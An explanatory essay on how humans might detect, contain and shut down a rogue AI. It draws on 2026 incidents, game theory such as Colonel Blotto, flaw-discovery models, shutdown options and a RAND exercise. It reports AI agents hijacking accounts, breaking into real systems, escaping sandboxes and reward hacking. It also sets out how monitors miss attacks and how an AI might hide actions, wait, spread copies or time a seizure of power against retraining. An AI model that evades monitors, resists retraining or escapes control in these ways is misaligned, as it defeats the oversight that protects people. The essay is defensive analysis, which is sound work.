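Later findings make the detection record look worse. OpenAI reports that its agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in one of its internal systems in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. People are likely to notice an outage, but if they don't expect their own AI system to cause one, they may look for a more ordinary explanation. The decision maker who dismissed the expert's warning made the same kind of error.

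According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, then discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had succeeded. The July attack came nearly two months after this probing.

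OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its August report mentioned the theft of a user's credential, but the researchers said the probing seemed to go beyond what the report described. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack, and OpenAI has accepted that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. Warnings are easier to recognise after the event, but The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

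Slow reporting can keep others from using a discovery. In June 2026, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government received a report 84 days later. Until officials know about an intrusion, they can't check for the same thing elsewhere.

People who know about a problem may also gain little by telling others. In another of Feinberg's examples, a café owner learns of roadworks that may delay his baker's Monday delivery. If he says nothing, he breaks even on average. If he tells her, she can use a clause in their contract to deliver on Tuesday at full price, which costs him 2, so he does better by not telling her. A company that discovers an embarrassing incident may face a similar choice, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary reports.

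Controlled tests give a fuller count, because the testers know how many times they ran the system. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. In one of them, a maintainer, whose job is to check and approve code for a software project, rejected malicious code. The attack needed the maintainer's approval, so it could fail even if nobody had foreseen it. One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code.

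Outside such tests, nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed, but two separate searches would allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents in its records, outside researchers find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The researchers have found a quarter of the developer's incidents, so if the searches are independent, their 10 incidents should also be about a quarter of the total, which would be 40. The two lists together contain 25 different incidents, so about 15 would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because incidents that are easy to spot tend to appear on both lists. The estimate would also be the same whether or not an AI was able to hide other incidents from both searches.

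## More places to attack and to defend

A defender who knows about every possible attack may lack the resources to guard against all of them at once. A front is a place, system or channel that one side can attack and the other must defend. In the game with doors, each side could choose only one front a night. In most conflicts both sides can spread their forces over many fronts, and adding fronts then changes the result even if neither side is more skilled.

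### Dividing forces

The mathematician Émile Borel described the standard model, now called the Colonel Blotto game, in 1921. Each side divides a fixed amount of force among the fronts without seeing the other side's division. The side that puts more force on a front wins it, and each side tries to win as many fronts as possible.

Suppose the richer side has 100 units of force, the poorer side has 10, and ties go to the richer side. With ten fronts or fewer, the richer side can put at least 10 units on every front, so the poorer side can't win any of them. With eleven fronts, the richer side would need 110 units to do this, which is more than it has.

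Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in 2006, and *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) explains the solution. The richer side has an average of one unit for each of the 100 fronts. Its best strategy is to put a random amount between 0 and 2 units on every front, with all amounts equally likely. If the poorer side puts x units on a front, up to 2, it wins there with probability x/2. Each unit therefore wins at most half a front on average, so ten units win at most five fronts on average, however the poorer side divides them.

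The poorer side can secure those five fronts by leaving each front empty 90% of the time and otherwise putting a random amount between 0 and 2 units on it. It then contests about ten fronts and wins about half of them. Kovenock and Roberson compare this strategy to guerrilla warfare. A large part of Roberson's proof shows that each side can choose random amounts like these without ever exceeding its total.

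When one side has a tenth of the other's force, it does less well with between 11 and 20 fronts. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) gives a corrected formula for this range, which puts the poorer side's expected share of n fronts at 2/n - 20/n².

| Number of fronts | Share the poorer side expects to win | Number it expects to win |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0% | 0 |
| 12 | 2.8% | 0.33 |
| 15 | 4.4% | 0.67 |
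| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 |

With 20 or more fronts, the share that the poorer side expects to win stays at 5%. Doubling the number of fronts halves the richer side's average force on each one, and the poorer side responds by contesting twice as many fronts with half as much force on each. Because its share stays the same, the number of fronts it expects to win keeps rising as fronts are added.

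The poorer side therefore has a reason to open new fronts. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, added an earlier stage in which either side can add fronts. The poorer side does so if the gap in resources is above a certain threshold, and the richer side never does. The extra fronts spread the richer side's force more thinly, so the poorer side more often happens to be stronger on one of them.

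Both sides in the model play perfectly, so this benefit comes from having fewer resources. A rogue AI that starts with little hardware and money would therefore gain from new fronts even without an advantage in intelligence. If it later had more resources than humans, new fronts would help humans instead.

The result also depends on the larger force at each front always winning. In a version that Lawrence Friedman solved in 1958, each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total force there. Both sides then spread their forces in proportion to what the fronts are worth. A side with 10 units against 100 wins one front in eleven on average, whether there are ten fronts or a thousand, so adding fronts increases the number it wins but not its share.

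### When one breach is enough

Losing five warehouses out of 100 is the same share as losing one out of 20, but the share lost is the wrong measure if a single breach gives the attacker everything. Suppose an attacker puts all 10 of its units on one front chosen at random. A defender with 100 units can match that force on at most ten fronts. If there are only ten fronts, the defender can stop every attack, but the attacker breaks through at least 50% of the time with 20 fronts and at least 90% of the time with 100.

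Kovenock and Roberson also describe a game in which one breach is enough and each side decides how much to spend. Suppose a breach is worth 1 to the attacker and costs the defender 1,000. With 100 fronts, the attacker doesn't attack 90% of the time and otherwise attacks a single random front. The defender protects all the fronts equally, and half of the attacks succeed. The chance of a breach is 5%, so the defender expects to lose 50 from breaches and spends an average of 50 on protection, for a total expected loss of 100. With 500 fronts, the chance of a breach rises to 25% and the total expected loss to 500. Each new front raises the defender's expected loss by the value of a breach to the attacker, even though the attacker never attacks more than one front.

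*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists as an advantage for attackers that they need only one success, and as an advantage for defenders that attackers must get through all the defences. Both can be true, because an attacker needs to open only one of ten doors side by side, but all ten if they are in a row. If each defence in a row stops nine attempts out of ten, independently of the others, only one attempt in a million gets past six of them. A seventh defence would then make up for a tenfold increase in attempts. This calculation fails if one trick, such as stealing an administrator's password, gets past every defence in the row.

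Speed also affects how well a row of defences works, because each one gives the defender time to notice the attack. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in the speed of detection relative to the speed of attack has as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. The paper points out that defenders can slow an attack down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave a system. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alerts.

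Defenders can also protect many fronts with a single investment. In an example based on another of Kovenock and Roberson's models, 100 fronts are each worth 10 to both sides, and a unit of force costs 1. If neither side has an advantage, both spend so much that neither can expect a net gain. If one side can buy 4 units of protection on every front for a total of 100, instead of the usual 400, it can expect a net gain of 300, while its opponent can still expect none.

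Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends that policymakers look for defences that protect many systems at once, since attackers already use methods that work on many targets at once. One such defence is a security update to a widely used program. However, a single flaw in shared software can expose everyone who uses it.

Which side needs only one success may also change during a conflict. An AI trying to copy itself out of a data centre needs only one way out. To keep power afterwards, it might have to defeat every group that could still stop it, and then the defenders would need only one success.

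### Wars between unequal powers

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested whether weaker powers do better when they fight differently from their opponents. He multiplied the size of each side's armed forces by its population, and halved the result for the stronger side because strong powers usually have other commitments. He then studied the wars between 1800 and 1998 in which the stronger side still had an advantage of at least five to one.

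He called a strategy direct if it aimed to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and indirect if it aimed to destroy the enemy's will. A weaker side could fight the invader's army directly in battle or indirectly through guerrilla war. A stronger side could attack the opposing army directly or use what he called barbarism, mainly systematic violence against civilians.

The weaker side won 24% of the wars in which both sides used the same type of strategy and 63% of those in which they used opposite types. The United States had about 53 times North Vietnam's strength by this measure and regularly destroyed its large units in battle. North Vietnam responded by moving more of its resources into the guerrilla war in the South, and eventually won.

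The second percentage comes from very few wars. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a table from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which continues the data to 2003. Both sides used the same type of strategy in 151 wars and opposite types in 22. The weaker side won 14 of the 22, and if it had lost three of those, its success rate would have been 50%. It won more wars in total, about 35, when both sides used the same type of strategy.

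Some of the coding decisions also favour the theory. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. This may have raised the weaker side's success rate more in wars with opposite strategies, which lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others. He also classified a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on the campaign's effectiveness. This made a failing campaign more likely to count as an indirect strategy, which the theory expects to fail against a direct defence.

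In 39 wars, the sides changed strategies or used several at once, and he assigned each of these wars a single type. When he counted each phase separately instead, the weaker side won 78% of the phases with opposite strategies and 23% of the rest. He considers using one type per war a harder test of his theory. But phases of the same war are not independent, and a losing side has more reason to change its strategy.

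Selection is also a problem. Arreguín-Toft says guerrillas need a safe refuge and a supportive population, and both would help a weaker side however it fought. Weak states that expected to lose may have given in without a war, and so be missing from the data. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that many civil and colonial wars lack records of forces or strategies, and that his statistics can show only a correlation.

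At most, the data suggest that having another way to fight helps the side with fewer resources. They are weak evidence about the effects of a large gap in intelligence, because humans led both sides in every war. Arreguín-Toft also expects guerrilla warfare to fail against an opponent willing to destroy the population that supports the guerrillas. People who hoped to wear down a hostile AI this way would be relying on it to have some reason for restraint.

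### When both sides invest more

The number of fronts can stay the same while both sides get better at covering them. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later. In their example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half of a country's border. A wall along the whole border costs about twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

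Garfinkel and Dafoe think France's Maginot Line may have been a real case. Germany invaded in 1940 through the area the fortifications didn't cover, and cost was a significant reason France hadn't extended them. If both countries had had twice the resources, the invasion might have been harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect this pattern everywhere, and doubt that it applies to missile defence.

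They do expect it in the search for unknown software flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives two reasons: attackers can use any flaw that the defenders have missed, and a system that never changes has a limited number of flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other side. The defenders immediately fix whatever they find. The attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, which happens with probability p(1 - p), so the expected number of usable flaws is 100p(1 - p).

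| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (invented example) | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides get equally better at finding flaws, the attackers benefit until each side finds half of them, and the defenders benefit after that. But if one flaw is enough for a successful attack, the defenders are hardly safer when each side finds 90% of the flaws than when each finds half. The defenders have to find nearly all of the flaws before the attackers are likely to have none left to use.

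Now suppose the attackers find 99% of the flaws, while the defenders find 90%. The attackers have 9.9 usable flaws, compared with 9 when both sides find 90%. Even perfect attackers would have only 10, because the defenders have fixed the rest. Greater skill helps attackers much more against poor defenders. If the defenders find only 10% of the flaws, attackers who improve from 50% to 99% increase their usable flaws from 45 to 89.

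The model assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other side finds. As with blocking an AI's plans, the defenders do better if they tend to find the same flaws as the attackers, and worse if they tend to find different ones. Even then, the attackers in the example could have at most 10 usable flaws, though these could include the most dangerous ones.

Real software also keeps changing. If new code adds ten flaws a month and defenders take an average of two months to find and fix each one, about 20 flaws will be open at any time. Better search can't reduce that number to zero, but halving the delay would halve it. AI that writes safer code would reduce the number of new flaws, but producing much more code could raise it again.

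It also matters which side finds a flaw first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a flaw as a race in which each side has a constant rate of discovery. If the defenders' rate is three times the attackers', the attackers find the flaw first a quarter of the time. In this model the defenders commit to their investment before the attackers decide how hard to search, so investment can deter an attack that is technically possible. Attackers have less reason to search if the defenders will probably find the flaw first or repair the system soon after a break-in.

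### What AI has found and defenders have fixed

AI systems were already finding many software flaws in 2025. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, gives several examples from that summer. In a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing time. Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of flaws in open-source projects.

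In their essay, Schneier and his co-authors argue that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI could increase it. Defenders used to have some time to install a fix after a flaw became public, but AI tools can now quickly turn public information into a working attack. The essay also describes a possible later stage in which organisations use AI to find and repair flaws in running software without waiting for the vendor. That order of events would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, although Schneier and his co-authors call their predictions speculation.

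Anthropic provided a larger test in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 6,202 of them affected more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic says the main limit on progress used to be finding flaws, and is now checking, reporting and fixing them.

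Fixes lagged far behind reports of flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that by May 22 Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, of which 97, or about 6%, were known to be fixed. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* counts only flaws of high or critical severity, which typically took about two weeks to fix. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 reported, or 14%.

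If fixes lag this far behind in the model, defenders lose most of what they gain from better search. Suppose each side finds 90% of the 100 flaws, but the defenders have fixed only 6% of those they found. The attackers then have about 85 usable flaws, instead of the 9 they would have if the defenders had fixed everything they found. A list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, so a successful search can give attackers another target.

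The long-term position may be better than the percentages suggest, because the project was only about a month old and some reports must have been very recent. But more time would help only if maintainers could keep up. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, according to a passage of the company's update quoted by longform.social. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor-quality bug reports written by AI.

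In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Schneier welcomes the discoveries but finds it strange that maintainers have fixed almost none of them. He thinks something is wrong with the data, and he objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, keeping Mythos away from attackers gives defenders little extra time, because attackers can find many of the same flaws with models they already have.

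Anthropic later published a ledger of findings, which allows some outside checks. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, describes a group of findings that included three false alarms, one bug with no effect on security, and one confirmed flaw. It also notes that some reported flaws may already be known or be in code that an attacker can't reach. These cases are too few to show how many of the 10,000 are real, but they are a reason not to treat the total as a count of usable attacks.

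Access to these tools is uneven. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In August OpenAI split its programme, Daybreak, into one tier for defensive work, such as reviewing code and testing fixes, and another for authorised research into flaws and attacks. Futurum Group reports that OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, succeeded at about 95% of advanced hacking tasks, while standard models managed 2% at most. The standard models may have refused many of the tasks, so their low scores don't show that they lack the ability.

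*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber conflict, argues that AI's overall effect on attack and defence depends partly on how people decide to develop and release the tools, and it expects the advantage to differ from one tool to another. The advantage can also differ between defenders. A large company with early access might find and fix 99% of its flaws, while a hospital with old software and a small technical staff fixes 10%. If attackers find 90% of the flaws in each system, then out of every 100 original flaws they can use about one against the company and 81 against the hospital. Attackers who can choose their target will choose the hospital, and if the two share a network, they may be able to reach the company through the hospital.

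## Shutting down and physically destroying an AI system

Defenders who can't guard every front can try to disable the attacker instead. For an AI, this means stopping the computers it runs on. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can run on any suitable computers with a copy. Like closing the building in the game with doors, a shutdown limits the loss only if it covers everything the opponent can use.

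Shutdown options range from a developer halting its own program to a government detonating nuclear weapons in space. The larger options reach more copies, but they need more people and do more damage. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Option | What it requires | How fast it works | What it misses | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run or service | A developer that controls its computers and is willing to stop | Minutes to hours | Copies outside the developer's control | Research time and customers' service |
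| Cutting power to a data centre | The right location, and control of its backup supply | Minutes to days | Copies at other sites, and weights stored on disks | Every other service at the site |
| Striking a data centre | A weapon within range and a leader willing to use it | Hours to days | Copies at other sites | The building, perhaps lives, perhaps peace |
| Disconnecting large parts of the internet | Network operators in many countries | About a day or longer | Copies already in place, private links and satellites | Payments, communications and other basic services |
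| Setting off electromagnetic pulses | Up to hundreds of nuclear explosions | Seconds for each pulse, with gaps between them | Shielded equipment | Power grids, and possibly far more if other states retaliate |

### Stopping a training run or a service

A developer that controls the hardware can stop its own system without anyone's permission. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single button for this, because a powerful system runs on many computers at once. Developers are therefore working on ways to detect dangerous behaviour and halt the work involved.

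OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. Because pausing is the default, nobody has to persuade others to stop while the damage continues.

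An hour may still be too long. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (an invented figure). A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes, while one of 100 megabits a second would need almost two days. Slow outgoing connections therefore give people more time to decide whether to shut the system down. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, according to Axios.

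Other tools cut off something a running AI needs. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, makes an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent uses. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could stop copies that nobody had located, if they ran on such chips. But Axios reports that today's versions would need strengthening against sophisticated tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips.

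### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work between July and September 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI slowed down also because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

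OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on August 28 and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in three incidents, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company responded by pausing outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for human review or a better monitor.

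In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, with internet access blocked.

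These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop while it controls the hardware. Neither company's account of the summer pauses mentions any attempt by a model to prevent them. Developers can also undo some of what a model has learned, a part of the defenders' home advantage that they wouldn't have against a human enemy. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

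However, the companies chose when to stop, and they mostly stopped after models had reached real systems. When OpenAI's agents caused an outage in early July, the company removed some exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and resumed its security tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed about a week later. Competition also makes stopping harder. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

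### Cutting the power and striking the building

Cutting the power to a data centre doesn't require the developer's consent, so it may still be possible if an AI has locked its developer out or the developer refuses to stop. But large data centres have batteries and generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more, so somebody has to shut off the backup supply as well as the grid connection. The weights also remain on the disks, so the AI can run again if the power returns.

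A strike can destroy the disks and chips as well. If the building is in another country, though, a strike is an act of war. titotal's missile would work well against an AI with one server farm but poorly against one with copies in fifty. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, left out strikes on power and computing infrastructure because he thought they would be difficult to extend to the whole world. He does think that cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if the authorities could identify specific targets.

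### Disconnecting the internet

Vermeer's paper is about an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to humanity. He examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. One is to shut down the internet so that the AI can't copy itself further or coordinate its existing copies.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

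The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other servers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only about a day after the root servers were shut down. A clever AI could use numerical addresses instead, and Vermeer calls the domain name system a solution to a human problem. Shutting it down might therefore hurt the defenders more than the AI.

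Physically disconnecting the network would be more thorough. There are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer doubts that anyone could disconnect all of them in time, but thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and certain groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still provide other routes.

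Each of these methods would at best contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet to coordinate. They would also have to cope with failures in finance, public safety and other services that depend on the internet.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics by inducing high voltages in wires. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a 1-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting off such an explosion.

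A larger bomb wouldn't help much, because above a certain size the electromagnetic pulse's peak strength stops rising. One explosion less than 100 kilometres up could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive over 75% of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

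Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulses would cripple the power grids and computers that people needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might end up in a stronger position than before. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable.

### Using AI against a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is specialised AI, in two forms. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Both would need advanced hacking skills and the ability to compete with an opponent that adapts.

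A hunter/killer might need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and would then be hard to control. A built-in kill switch for digital vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI could also exploit it. However, the defenders could give their AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on a hunter/killer, if capability depends on computing power.

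He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. Overall, he concludes that existing technical tools probably can't defeat an AI that has already spread around the world. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. Because he studied only global measures that one country could take alone, his results aren't evidence against smaller, earlier shutdowns.

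### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to diagnose the crisis and recommend a course of action to the president.

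In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first turn could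 rule out the best response in the second.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences around critical infrastructure. Players in every run also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and many belonged to private companies or came from foreign manufacturers. Some players thought off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since software controls might already be compromised.

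Many players thought an effective response to the AI in the second turn might be almost impossible, largely because the scenario began after the AI had spread. The exercise is more useful for showing what officials would look for but not have, including a list of systems to disconnect, secure communications and a private channel to China.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Governments could also try to stop a dangerous AI before it is built. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter one another, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from seeking a decisive advantage through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks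 and if necessary with strikes on data centres.

The proposal includes steps to keep sabotage from turning into a wider war. States would build data centres far from cities, give one another some view of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 to the state that completes it. The threat of sabotage deters that state only if sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed, because at lower odds the project is still worth attempting. The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. If it would lose 40 from retaliation and sabotage works half the time, it gains from sabotage only if the completed project would harm it by more than 80.

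Both requirements are open to doubt. Rivals may not know how close a project is to success, since progress can come from better algorithms as well as from visible new buildings. Sabotage may only delay the project if the developers have copies of their work elsewhere, and the threat of it gives them a reason to disperse or bury their data centres. A state might also strike because it has overestimated a rival's progress, and so start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

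Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because everyone can see the attack that would trigger a response. Deterrence by sabotage requires states to agree on when an unfinished project has become too dangerous. It also deters only governments and developers, not an AI that has already escaped.

### When a shutdown works

A shutdown is most likely to succeed before the AI has made many copies of itself. Suppose defenders try to remove every copy at once, with a 99% chance of success for each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of removing all the copies is 90% if there are 10, 37% if there are 100, and almost zero if there are 1,000. If the number of copies starts at one and doubles every day, a ten-day delay reduces the chance of removing them all from 99% to almost zero. Removing most of the copies would still weaken the AI, but the remaining copies could spread again.

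So defenders need early warning, which monitoring doesn't always provide. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, it missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't show how often the monitoring would catch ordinary misbehaviour. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

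Someone also needs the authority to act on a warning. OpenAI's staff have a rule for what to do if they are still unsure after 30 minutes. The players in RAND's exercise had no such rule, and they would have needed help from companies and governments that might not agree with them. A government can settle some of this in advance by deciding who may order a shutdown, who must carry it out and what evidence is enough.

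The amount of evidence needed to justify a shutdown depends on the loss the shutdown would cause. In the next illustration, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000. A shutdown is worthwhile if the loss it causes is less than 1,000 multiplied by the probability of catastrophe and by the chance that the shutdown prevents it.

| Option (invented figures) | Cost | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe needed to justify it |
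|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one developer's training | 1 | 90% | 0.11% |
| Cutting power to a region's data centres | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Disconnecting the internet | 200 | 30% | 67% |
| Setting off electromagnetic pulses | 500 | 20% | Never justified |

A developer can therefore justify a pause on weak evidence, while a government that waits until only the internet shutdown is left must be fairly sure of disaster to justify using it. With these figures, the most destructive option is never worthwhile, because it causes a loss of 500 and prevents an average loss of only 200, even if catastrophe is certain.

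Acting on weak evidence means accepting many false alarms. If a developer paused each time the probability of catastrophe was 0.11%, it would pause about 900 times for every real catastrophe. People may stop taking the alarms seriously long before then. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Short, inexpensive pauses are easier to keep up, but safeguards use resources even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

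### Would a capable AI wait?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a capable AI would not start a fight it expected to lose. If it understood that people could switch it off, it would behave well while they gave it more hardware and responsibility. It would turn against them only once it had copies that nobody could reach, or enough resources to do without human help. On this view, people could shut down or destroy an AI system today, but would no longer be able to by the time they saw a reason to.

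The opposing view is that less capable systems will come first and make mistakes that give them away. The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Models broke into real systems for the sake of a test result, and the companies responded with pauses and stricter controls.

But the systems that people catch are a biased sample. Suppose that out of 100 systems with dangerous aims, 90 act early and 10 wait. If developers catch 80% of those that act early, 28 dangerous systems remain, and the share that are patient has risen from a tenth to more than a third. The incidents are therefore evidence that some systems act rashly, but we can't tell from them how many others are waiting.

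Developers don't reliably catch even rash systems in advance. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later saw in its incidents. It found those incidents, in just six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs afterwards. Better results in later tests are also hard to interpret. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI. Astra may be much better behaved, but a model that recognised it was being tested would have got the same score.

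Waiting is risky for the AI too. In another invented example, an AI has a 5% chance of seizing power today and would have a 50% chance in a year, but its developer may replace or retrain it before then. If the chance of replacement or retraining is 80%, waiting gives the AI a 10% chance of success and is still the better plan. If it is 95%, waiting gives only a 2.5% chance, and the AI does better by acting now, while people can still shut it down. Frequent replacement could therefore cause conflicts earlier, when the defenders are stronger, unless the AI expects its successors to share its aims.

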